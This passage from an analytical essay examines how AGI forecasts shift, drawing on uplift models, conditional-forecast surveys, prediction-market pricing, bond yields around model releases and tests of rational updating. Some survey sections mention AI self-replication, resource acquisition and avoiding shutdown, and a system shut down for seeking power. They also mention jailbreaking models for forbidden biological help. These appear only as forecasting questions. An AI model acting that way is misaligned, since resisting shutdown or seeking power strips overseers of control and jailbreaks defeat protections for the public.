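The formula subtracts 1 because an uplift of 1 means no help. Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for u, 20 for U and five months for D. With these values, u − 1 has to grow 19-fold, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. The automated coder would therefore arrive in spring 2028, 21 months after summer 2026.

The present uplift is uncertain. METR had measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to join the study. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, a present uplift of 1.2 gives a wait of 33 months, and an uplift of 4 gives 13 months. Forecasters who agree about the future could therefore give dates from autumn 2027 to spring 2029, depending on their estimate of the present uplift.

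The table classifies the main reasons for these revisions and adjustments.

| When | Reason | Date moves | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| During 2025 | AI was speeding up research less than the project had assumed | Later | Capability |
| December 2025 | New model represents power, data-centre and chip limits, according to 一色 | Later | Change of model |
| April 2026 | Time horizons doubling every 4 to 4.5 months | Earlier | Capability |
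| Summer 2026 | New methods based on coding uplift and revenue | Slightly earlier | Change of model, using capability evidence |
| Summer 2026 (Lifland) | Training data may be harder to replace than the model assumes | Later | Bottleneck |
| Summer 2026 (Halstead) | He expects more spending on AI infrastructure than he did in December | Earlier | Easing bottleneck |
| Summer 2026 (Halstead) | A new model may match human experts' judgement about research | Earlier | Capability |

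In 2026 these forecasters mostly used measured quantities, such as a doubling time, as evidence of capabilities, while they more often accounted for bottlenecks by adjusting for things the model might have missed. Halstead, for example, lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly to allow for unknown problems. He also worried that AI's reliability and alignment might improve more slowly than its technical skill, limiting the uplift more than they already do.

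Kokotajlo became more confident because all three methods gave him similar dates. He also judged that events were moving at about 75% of the speed in *AI 2027*, which implied an automated coder in mid-2027. A speed of 60% would imply early 2028. The agreement between the methods is less reassuring because he chose the inputs for all of them himself. The three forecasters acknowledged that they might have leaned towards values that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing his inputs for it.

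### Waiting for a missing ability

Other forecasters predict later dates because they think current systems lack some ability that more computing power won't supply. For the former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel and the researcher Ege Erdil, one such ability is continual learning, which means improving from experience after training. A new employee learns a company's habits over several months, but a language model that starts each task afresh does not, even if it performs well at first.

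Karpathy told Patel that AGI was about a decade away. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) still reported this as his view in early 2026, and said his reason was that current AI agents are not close to general capability. One line on a trade blog is weak evidence that he had not changed his forecast, and it doesn't show whether Patel or Erdil changed theirs. The phrase "a decade away" can also hide a revision, because anyone who repeats it a year later has pushed the predicted date out by a year.

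These forecasters could leave their dates unchanged as benchmark scores rise without contradicting themselves. If continual learning is the bottleneck, a better mathematics score is about equally likely whether or not AGI is near, so it should barely change their forecasts. A system that learned a job over several months would be much stronger evidence that AGI is near. A forecaster who had named continual learning as the missing ability should then move her date much earlier, unless she can name another missing ability that is just as important.

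Something similar happened on a small scale with "research taste", the judgement about which research is worth doing, which many people expected to hold back AI research. In summer 2026, preliminary results from P-Zero Research suggested that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. Halstead expected an automated coder sooner because of this. Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly research taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale, but Kokotajlo left his at 3 because it was already higher. METR's November 2026 finding that models produced no useful evaluations of their own is a reason for caution, since most research choices don't have checkable answers.

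### Who answered, and what they were answering

Some of these revisions may have happened because new forecasters joined, rather than because existing ones changed their minds. The number of people forecasting weakly general AI on Metaculus grew from about 20 in early 2020 to 747 in spring 2023. ChatGPT brought AI to the attention of many people who had never thought about timelines, and those who then joined a forecasting site were probably more impressed by it than average. The median could have moved by decades even if the original 20 forecasters had kept their dates.

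New participants are a weaker explanation for later changes. The general AI question had 1,741 forecasters in August 2025 and about 1,900 in October 2026, so newcomers made up less than a tenth of the total. They could still have had an outsized effect because Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts. AI Impacts invites a new group of recently published researchers each time, so turnover in a rapidly growing field could also explain some of the change in its results. But its date moved sharply in the same period as Metaculus's, and the two groups recruit in very different ways, which makes turnover a less likely explanation for both shifts. LEAP's matched panel avoids this problem, and its forecasts moved much less. This suggests that turnover can exaggerate revisions, although LEAP covered a different period and asked about impact instead of dates.

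Forecasts can also appear to shift because the source, milestone or assumptions have changed. TechBullion describes expert opinion as falling from 2060 or later to 2033, but its 2033 date comes from Metaculus, while the survey of AI researchers moved only from 2061 to 2042. The AI Futures Project changed its milestone from the superhuman coder to the automated coder. In summer 2026 it also decided that its dates would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Its earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for such delays. Dropping that allowance would make a forecast earlier even if the forecaster had learned nothing new about AI.

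Surveys, prediction markets and computing-power models have all shifted towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift is more convincing because these methods show it independently. But the people who use them saw ChatGPT at the same time and often read one another's forecasts. Their agreement is good evidence that the news was striking, but it isn't three separate confirmations that AGI is close.

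Even when the same people answer the same question, several pieces of news usually arrive together, so it is hard to tell which one changed their forecasts. In the first half of 2026, forecasters saw longer time horizons, better coding tools, fast-growing revenue and larger plans for data centres. Revenue can be evidence of capability, because customers pay for useful systems, or of an easing bottleneck, because it pays for chips. Metaculus lets users vote on "key factors", but the votes do little to separate these explanations. In October 2025, the factors listed for Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) included a war over Taiwan, with 27 votes, and an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna, apparently a joke, with 22. Reliable long chains of actions by AI agents had one vote, and delays to power grids and permits had none.

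The AI Futures Project's public model is more useful for separating causes, because readers can change one input at a time and see how far the date moves. They can see how much a shorter doubling time changes the model's result, but not how much it influenced Kokotajlo's or Lifland's own forecasts.

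## What do conditional forecasts show about what would change forecasters' minds?

A conditional forecast can show which of several pieces of news mattered when they arrive together, which a revised date can't. The survey asks a forecaster how likely an outcome is, then how likely it would be if one particular event happened. The difference between the two answers is how much she thinks news of that event would change her forecast.

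A forecaster's answer to a conditional question reflects both what the event would cause and what else it would tell her about the world. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked superforecasters how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. On average, they would lower their estimates by about a fifth if no AI system by 2070 were both generally capable and "aligned", meaning roughly that it reliably does what people intend. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that respondents lowered their estimates, rather than raising them, because they took such a world to be one without AGI of any kind. Similarly, a forecaster might expect AGI sooner after a power shortage at data centres if she reads it as a sign of enormous demand.

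### What a question is worth

A question is valuable if its answer would probably move the forecast a long way. Let U be the outcome and c the event. The average movement is:

P(c) × |P(U | c) − P(U)| + P(not c) × |P(U | not c) − P(U)|

The panel member in the Bayes' rule example has a 30% forecast for AGI by 2040, which would rise to 46.2% if a certain mathematics result appeared this year and fall to 19.7% if it did not. These three forecasts imply a 39% chance that the result appears, so her forecast would move by an average of 0.39 × 16.2 + 0.61 × 10.3, or about 12.6 percentage points.

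Now suppose she sees a 2% chance that, this year, an AI system will learn an unfamiliar job over several months as a new employee would. Seeing this happen would raise her forecast to 90%. Not seeing it would lower her forecast only to 28.8%, so the average movement is 2.4 points. The answer to the mathematics question would move her forecast about five times as much on average, although neither possible answer would move it as far as seeing such a system would.

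The Forecasting Research Institute measures each movement by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives large movements extra weight. For a forecast that moves from q to p, it is:

D(p, q) = p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln[(1 − p) / (1 − q)]

The institute averages D over the question's two possible answers, then divides by the value of learning for certain whether U will happen. The result is the share of her uncertainty that the forecaster expects the answer to remove. It is 6.4% for the mathematics result and 2.7% for the job-learning system, so the mathematics result still ranks higher, but the gap is narrower.

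### A capability that arrived early

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The institute then asked them how each of thirteen possible AI capabilities would change their estimates.

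| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were protections against "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into giving forbidden help) and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The institute's memo, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, also mentions requiring developers to keep the most advanced models' weights private. The experts expected a capability to multiply the risk about fivefold, and policy to undo most of a similar increase.

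Most participants expected AI to reach the virology threshold after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Forecasters have also misjudged when AI would reach other capabilities, but here their conditional answers imply how much they should revise their forecasts. Someone who held the median views and learned that AI had passed the test should have raised her estimate from 0.3% to about 1.5%.

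### Pace or effects

Conditional questions can also show where a disagreement lies. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Everyone forecast the American economy first without conditions, and then under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress to 2030. They also gave each scenario a probability. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now.

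The median forecast for annual growth was 2.5% in every group, above the 2.0% typical of official and private medium-run forecasts. If progress was rapid, economists expected large changes, but well short of explosive growth. They forecast annual growth of 3.5% and a fall in the share of adults in the labour force from 62% to 55% by 2050. Experts overall attributed about half of this fall to AI.

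Economists' growth forecasts can differ because they disagree about how likely rapid progress is or about how much it would raise growth. In a hypothetical example of the first kind, two economists both expect growth of 3.5% with rapid progress and 2.3% without it, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 40%. Their overall forecasts are 2.4% and 2.8%, and they would agree completely if rapid progress arrived. In an example of the second kind, two economists both give rapid progress a 25% chance and expect 2.3% growth without it, but one expects 3% growth with it and the other 8%. Their overall forecasts are 2.5% and 3.7%, and the gap between them would grow from 1.25 points to 5 if rapid progress arrived.

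Karger and colleagues found that experts' beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy explained more of the variation in their long-run forecasts than their beliefs about how fast AI would improve. This contradicts Cunningham's 2025 argument that the pace of AI is the main source of disagreement. The average economist gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61.4% chance. Economists' reasons for still expecting fairly ordinary growth included slow adoption, an ageing population and shortages of infrastructure, most of which are bottlenecks between a working system and its effect on output.

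The division may exaggerate the role of economic effects, because the scenarios stop in 2030 and some of the forecasts run to 2050. Two people who agree about AI in 2030 could expect very different progress over the following 20 years, and the resulting difference in their forecasts would count as a disagreement about effects. "Rapid" is also a broad category, so one respondent may picture AI that barely meets the description while another pictures something far beyond it.

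### What optimists and pessimists said would move them

Forecasters divide in a similar way over whether AI will cause a catastrophe. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts concerned about the danger in spring 2023. The median sceptic gave a 0.1% chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent collapse by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. Over eight weeks, both groups read, argued and looked for "cruxes", near-term questions whose answers would change their estimates. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention policymakers and the public had given AI risk since GPT-4.

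One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said that demonstrations would change their minds, so a positive finding would worry them. A negative finding would reassure the concerned group, because years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing. But a typical pair from opposite camps expected the answer to narrow their gap only from 22.7 points to 21.5.

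Individual forecasts could move more. For at least half the participants in each group, some question was at least 5% to 10% as informative as an oracle's answer. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant whose forecast is 25% and who thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening. Her forecast would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it did not. A sceptic with a forecast of 1%, also considering an event with a 20% chance, would rise to 3.4% or fall to 0.4%. But the two camps usually named different questions, so an answer that moved one would often not move the other.

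Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues (2024), in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, suggest that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would resolve much of the disagreement, since otherwise they would already disagree less. The first pair of economists is a counterexample, because they disagree only about how likely an event is, and seeing whether it happens would bring them together. The small effect of the METR question therefore reflects how differently these two camps would still interpret the same finding.

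*Conditional Trees* interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to find better questions. A team turned their suggestions into 75 precise questions, and small groups rated the most promising ones. The rated questions that would resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative to superforecasters as popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. The table gives the value of some events as a percentage of the value of an oracle's answer about human extinction.

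| Event | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel or other basics, by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years to 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system because it sought power, by 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Machines reach parity with human intelligence, by 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |
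| No AI system is both generally capable and aligned, by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

Parity with human intelligence is the clearest capability milestone here, but it would barely change the superforecasters' views. They had already given it a 53% chance, and most of them saw little connection between parity and extinction. A question about restrictions on computing power, which is closer to bottleneck evidence, had an informational value of only 0.13% for them. Both studies are about catastrophe, though, and either event could greatly change a forecaster's expected date for AGI without changing their view of the danger.

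The ratings are also fragile. Only seven or eight superforecasters and four to six experts rated each question, and none of the differences between questions was statistically significant. The top score for 2030 came mostly from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but said it would raise her estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. The other superforecasters thought the event more likely and on average would hardly have changed their estimates of extinction.

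People also seem poor at guessing what would change someone else's mind. McCaslin and colleagues asked five people who knew the concerned experts' views well to choose questions on the experts' behalf. For questions resolving by 2030, the five people's ratings ran opposite to the experts' own. A question picked at random from the bottom half of the list came second.

### Do people change their forecasts as they said they would?

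All these results depend on people knowing how they would react, and McCaslin and colleagues say there is little evidence that they do. Many of their respondents at first rated an event and extinction together as more likely than extinction alone, which is impossible. Two of the seven superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey had raised their estimates of the probability of extinction about fourfold since the previous summer, from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%. Those changes were bigger than most of the questions would have produced on average, and no question had yet resolved. McCaslin and colleagues propose surveying participants again when the first questions resolve in 2030.

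One study has already gone back to its forecasters after the results came out. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a trial run by the non-profit Active Site. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had language models from mid-2025. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the group with models to complete all three main tasks. Only 6.6% and 5.2% did, so the models gave no measurable help.

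Before seeing these results, the forecasters had estimated the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 and said how different trial results would change their estimates. Three months later, 65 of them answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, as the results suggested they should, while nine raised them and 30 left them unchanged. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

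This evidence only partly supports conditional forecasts, because medians and counts can't show whether each forecaster moved as far as she had said she would. The forecasters had also seen one another's answers by then, and their estimates moved closer together, so some of the change may have come from seeing those answers rather than from the trial.

The earlier biosecurity survey provides a rougher and less encouraging check. Its experts said that AI matching top virologists on the test would raise the risk to 1.5%. Active Site's forecasters answered at least four months after o3 had matched them, yet their initial median was 0.3%, even though their broader definition of an outbreak also covered one that caused $1 trillion of damage. They were a separate sample, and some may not have known about o3's result or may have expected safeguards to limit the risk.

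They may also have had a good reason not to follow the earlier answers. An expert who imagines AI matching top virologists probably also imagines it being useful in a laboratory. The models of mid-2025 could answer the written questions, but the trial's novices still struggled with the practical work. The condition was met without much of what the experts had expected to accompany it, so an estimate well below 1.5% could be sensible.

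## How do prediction markets and asset prices respond?

Traders put money behind their forecasts, so prices might show how people really respond to news, while surveys only record what people say. But prices don't show the reasons behind those forecasts. They also depend on interest rates, contract wording and who has money to spare, and these matter more the further away the milestone is.

Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket bet real money, traders on Manifold bet play money, and forecasters on Metaculus stake nothing. In a column apparently from December 2025, The Information's *When Will We Reach AGI—And Other Prediction Market Bets* reported that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI the following year. Manifold's traders thought AGI was equally likely to arrive before or after 2036. These figures are hard to compare because the first is about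 whether OpenAI will announce AGI within a year and the second is about when anyone will build it.

Real stakes don't guarantee better forecasts. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019), people traded on geopolitical events and stated their own probability before each trade. When combined using a good aggregation rule, the stated probabilities were at least as accurate as the market prices.

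### Why a distant contract gives a poor probability

Someone who buys a $1 contract at price p pays p now and gets $1 later if the event happens. Someone who sells it puts up 1 − p and gets $1 if the event doesn't happen. In both cases the money is out of reach until the contract expires. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, worked out what this does to prices. Let q be a trader's probability for the event, and let b be the factor by which she wants her money to grow over the life of the contract. She will buy only if

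q > p × b

and sell only if

1 − q > (1 − p) × b

If a contract costs 80 cents and a trader wants 10% growth, so that b is 1.1, she buys only if she thinks the event is more than 88% likely and sells only if she thinks it is less than 78% likely. If she thinks it is 85% likely, she stays out, even though she thinks the contract is too cheap. Her estimate has to be more than eight points above the price before she buys, but only more than two points below it before she sells. This usually keeps out more potential buyers than sellers, so the price drifts down towards 50 cents. The same process pushes prices below 50 cents up, so contracts on likely events end up too cheap and contracts on unlikely events too expensive.

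The distortion becomes extreme over the periods that matter for AGI. The table applies the two conditions to traders who could earn 5% a year elsewhere but earn no interest on the platform.

| Time to expiry | Most that someone certain of Yes would pay | Least at which someone certain of No would sell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 95 cents | 5 cents |
| 5 years | 78 cents | 22 cents |
| 10 years | 61 cents | 39 cents |
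| 25 years | 30 cents | 70 cents |

A five-year contract on something impossible could therefore stay at 20 cents without anyone having enough incentive to correct the price. For contracts longer than about 14 years, no price would attract both buyers and sellers, however strongly they disagreed. These limits are looser if traders can find a buyer and sell early, but a trader who counts on doing so has to forecast the price as well as the event.

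Page and Clemen tested the idea on 1,787 markets from Intrade, a betting exchange, with more than 500,000 transactions. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. In political markets the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. The bias was stronger when more than 100 days remained. The longest market ran for less than two years, so applying the result to an AGI contract that expires in 2035 relies on the theory rather than data.

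The theory implies that nobody should trade a year-long contract at 2 or 98 cents, but people did, and those extreme prices were fairly well calibrated. Page and Clemen suggest that some of those traders enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence the published price.

After excluding markets with almost no trading, Page and Clemen found that busier markets were not measurably better calibrated than quiet ones. Their test didn't measure how markets respond to news, and a quiet market can still respond slowly or erratically.

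Paying interest on traders' deposits should reduce the bias in long contracts, but the bias persisted on Intrade, which paid interest on balances above $20,000. Good traders may expect to earn far more than bank interest by moving their money from one short contract to the next, so they have little reason to leave it in a long one. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a later study of calibration in different kinds of market, describes the earlier evidence as broadly positive but mixed, which is a fair reason to trust short contracts more than long ones.

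### What AI contracts react to

AI contracts attract the most money when they concern near-term events that are easy to check. Polymarket's *Will GPT-5 be released on August 7?* drew 1,305 traders and $2 million in bets in 2025. Its rules required a release to the general public but set no standard for the model's performance.

The price history of that question shows traders responding to news about a company's release schedule. In the week of the release, Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week* put Polymarket's odds of a release by 10 August at 75%. It attributed the rise to press leaks and to remarks by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on a podcast and on X. The traders' information was good, and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. But a model's release can slip by a month for reasons that have no bearing on when AGI arrives.

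Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* came closer to asking about a milestone, but it too depended on a statement. It would have resolved Yes if OpenAI had called GPT-5 AGI on release, whatever the model could do, and it resolved No the day after the release. The Kalshi and Polymarket contracts on an AGI announcement have the same weakness. A company may have legal or commercial reasons to use the word early or to avoid it for years, so the price of such a contract could rise just because OpenAI changed its marketing.

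Insider trading further complicates the timing. Some people speculated that large purchases from new accounts in the GPT-5 markets came from traders who knew the date, and The Information reports that companies are rushing to stop employees from betting on confidential information. Insider trading can make a price more accurate, but it can also move the price before the news is public. When that happens, measuring only the jump on the day of the announcement underestimates the response.

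A good test of how traders weigh a demonstration would use a contract on a capability, with fixed rules and steady trading, and a demonstration that came with no other relevant news at the same time. The GPT-5 release contracts traded steadily, but they covered a product release rather than a capability. The AGI announcement prices come from a single point in time, so they don't show how prices moved in response to any news.

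### Should interest rates rise before AGI?

Government bonds avoid some of these problems. They trade in enormous volumes, pay interest and run for up to 30 years or more. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that their yields should reveal whether investors expect transformative AI. The argument rests on a standard formula for the real interest rate r, which is the rate after inflation:

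r = ρ + γg + m

Here ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and m is the yearly chance of extinction. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in 20 years or to die before then, and when they save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates. If γ is 1, an extra three percentage points of expected growth adds three points to the interest rate. A 1% yearly risk of extinction adds one point.

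Chow and colleagues define aligned transformative AI as technology that raises world economic growth above 30% a year. When they first published their argument in January 2023, real interest rates on bonds lasting 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely within that time, or the market was badly wrong.

Their evidence for the link between growth and rates includes inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, where higher real rates preceded faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Those periods overlap, so the charts contain far fewer independent cases than they appear to. Chow and colleagues add inflation forecasts from 89 countries and a measure of patent shocks, and find similar results. All of this evidence comes from periods of ordinary growth, far below 30%.

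The main objection is that the people who price bonds may not be the ones who get rich from AI. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces the abstract of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca. In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe bonds falls to nearly zero. AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. Other savers expect no such gains and may lose wages, so they want the safety of bonds.

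A year earlier, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) presented a model in which interest rates rise substantially before transformative AI arrives. In that model, households' wealth at the time of the invention determines how much AI labour they control. Maresca's two models move rates in opposite directions because they make different assumptions about ownership, which is a strong reason not to treat low rates as proof of long timelines.

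Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that "economic growth" can mean different things. If AI brings new goods that people are eager to buy, for example, future money keeps more of its value to them, so they have less reason to stop saving.

Even if the formula holds, low rates could reflect either doubts about capability or belief in bottlenecks. An investor may expect AGI by 2030 and still forecast modest growth because of regulation, slow adoption or a lack of power stations. Many of the economists Karger and colleagues surveyed held roughly similar views, and they would see no reason for rates to soar.

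### Bond yields around model releases

The level of interest rates reflects many things, including wars and pensions, so *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks at how rates change around the release of new AI models. An earlier version used 15 release dates, according to MIT Sloan. A July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

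Long-term yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. The decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release and lasted for about six weeks after it. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

Andrews and Farboodi then split the releases by whether Metaculus's median date for general AI moved earlier or later around each one. To test whether the declines could be due to chance, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same calendar years. The table shows how often changes as extreme would occur by chance, corrected for testing many bonds at once.

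| Releases | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| 17 where Metaculus's date moved earlier | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| 13 where it moved later | 97.6% | 74.4% |

The declines are concentrated around releases that forecasters took as good news. The result is weaker over the longer window. A different test, which shifts the bond data in time relative to the release dates, gives a p-value of 12% for the 17 encouraging releases. Dropping two or three well-chosen releases can also remove the statistical significance, although the direction stays the same. Other events within a six-week window can also affect bonds. For example, GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed.

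The direction is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues predict. With γ at 2, the simple formula implies that the average release lowered either expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome is extinction or unlimited abundance, either of which would make bonds worthless to their owners. Under the growth interpretation, the declines add up to 1.47 points over 30 releases. Official forecasts for US growth are typically around 2%, so investors would have had to stop expecting most of that growth because AI was improving. Andrews and Farboodi themselves find such numbers surprisingly large, and they consider other explanations.

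Maresca's account of who gains from AI is one explanation for the fall in yields. Another is that AI enriches people who already save a lot and who put some of the gains into bonds. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a post by three finance researchers, offers a third explanation, that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. If so, the price of insurance against an American default should have fallen, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in it. None of these accounts explains why yields fell after good news but didn't rise after bad news. The "bad" releases may not have been very bad, since Metaculus's probability of human-level AI by 2040 still rose by an average of half a percentage point around them.

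The choice of models also matters. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated an earlier version of the study with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Yields rose by about 0.1 points around the median open release, and including these releases made the cumulative effect hard to distinguish from zero. Andrews and Farboodi report that their newer results still hold when they add Meta and DeepSeek, two developers of open models. The evidence reasonably supports the claim that bond investors respond to AI releases, but not the claim that they expect lower growth.

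Investment by large technology firms, by contrast, implies that they expect a boom. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) note that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, a sum forecast to roughly double in 2026. They argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match. The firms' executives may, however, be more optimistic than the average bondholder.

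### Nvidia and DeepSeek

On 27 January 2025, shares in the chip designer Nvidia fell about 17%, and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value. A week earlier the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek had also reported that the final training run for R1's underlying model cost under $6 million. The episode combined a demonstrated capability with signs that a bottleneck had eased, since good models seemed to need less computing power than investors had thought.

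Both parts of that news are reasons to forecast an earlier date for AGI. Nvidia's shares fell anyway, because its profits depend on how many chips developers buy, so even investors who became more optimistic about AI could have sold. Others may have worried that Nvidia's American customers would face cheap Chinese competition. The timing is also hard to explain, because DeepSeek had published the cost figure in its technical report in December, a month before the story became famous and the shares fell.

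Chow and colleagues had warned that shares are a poor guide to timelines. Faster growth raises future profits, but it may also raise the interest rate at which investors discount them, and a risk of extinction lowers share prices whatever happens to profits. Consistent with this, Andrews and Farboodi found little pattern in Nvidia's shares around the 30 releases they studied. The crash of 27 January falls inside the 30-day windows for five of those releases, from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 30 January to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 on 27 February, so the bond movements attributed to those five include any effect of the crash.

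None of this market evidence directly compares capability news with bottleneck news. Every event in the bond study is a product release, and even a disappointing release is news about capability. A comparison would also need dates when investors learned about limits, such as new export controls on chips or cancelled power projects, and would need to track the same bonds around both sets of dates. Model releases are easy to date because companies announce them on a particular day, but shortages tend to emerge over months, and suppliers and their investors may have traded on a shortage long before anyone reports it.

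## Do forecasters react too much or too little to news?

If bond investors could foresee that yields would fall over the next six weeks, they would buy today, and yields would fall at once. The same reasoning applies to a forecast. Someone who gives AGI by 2040 a 30% chance but expects to say 40% next month must already have reasons for the higher figure, so she should say 40% now. A rational forecast therefore has no predictable drift. If pₜ is today's probability and pₜ₊₁ is the next one, then

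E(pₜ₊₁, given what she knows today) = pₜ

where E is the average over everything she might learn. The panel member who was waiting for a mathematics result follows this rule, because the two forecasts she might move to, weighted by their probabilities, average out at her present 30%.

Both kinds of error break the rule. A forecaster who under-reacts revises too little after a piece of news, then keeps revising in the same direction as she catches up. One who over-reacts revises too much and later has to reverse part of the change. In either case, someone who had studied her past revisions could predict the next one.

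### Comparing movement with uncertainty

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a single revision was the right size, because they would need to know how informative the news really was. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test that doesn't need this information. It compares how much forecasts move with how much uncertainty they remove:

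movement = sum of (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²

uncertainty = p(1 − p)

Uncertainty is highest at 50%, where it is 0.25, and falls to zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single step, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(2pₜ − 1)(pₜ − pₜ₊₁)

If the forecast has no drift, pₜ₊₁ equals pₜ on average, so the expression averages zero. The average is positive, indicating excess movement, when forecasts tend to drift back towards 50%.

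Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the equality with a forecast of whether two coin tosses will both land heads. The forecast starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, it drops to 0% and stays there, for a total movement of 0.0625. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, which equals the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

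Now suppose a forecaster gives an event successive probabilities of 0.3, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7. Her movement is 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.09, or 0.22. Her uncertainty is 0.21 at both the start and the end, so her three revisions have not reduced it.

That isn't evidence of irrationality, because the equality holds only on average and a rational forecaster will sometimes get conflicting news. Under Augenblick and Rabin's bound, a rational forecaster who starts at 30% and follows a question until it resolves has at most a 5% chance of exceeding a movement of about 2.5. Reaching that level would take about 28 swings of 30 points each.

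A single series with very little movement is even weaker evidence. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe, and who has a 50% chance of making one in each of the three weeks before the vote. His chance of winning starts at 12.5% and doubles each week he avoids a gaffe, to 25%, 50% and then 100%. Each step is correct, because the forecast also had a 50% chance of dropping to zero that week, but someone who saw only this series might think the forecaster was slow to recognize the obvious.

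The test therefore needs many series, so that lucky and unlucky runs cancel out. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin want a total movement of at least 3, which about 15 resolved questions starting at 30% would produce. The questions also need to depend on different news, because fifty forecasts that all jump when the same AI model comes out are closer to one series than to fifty.

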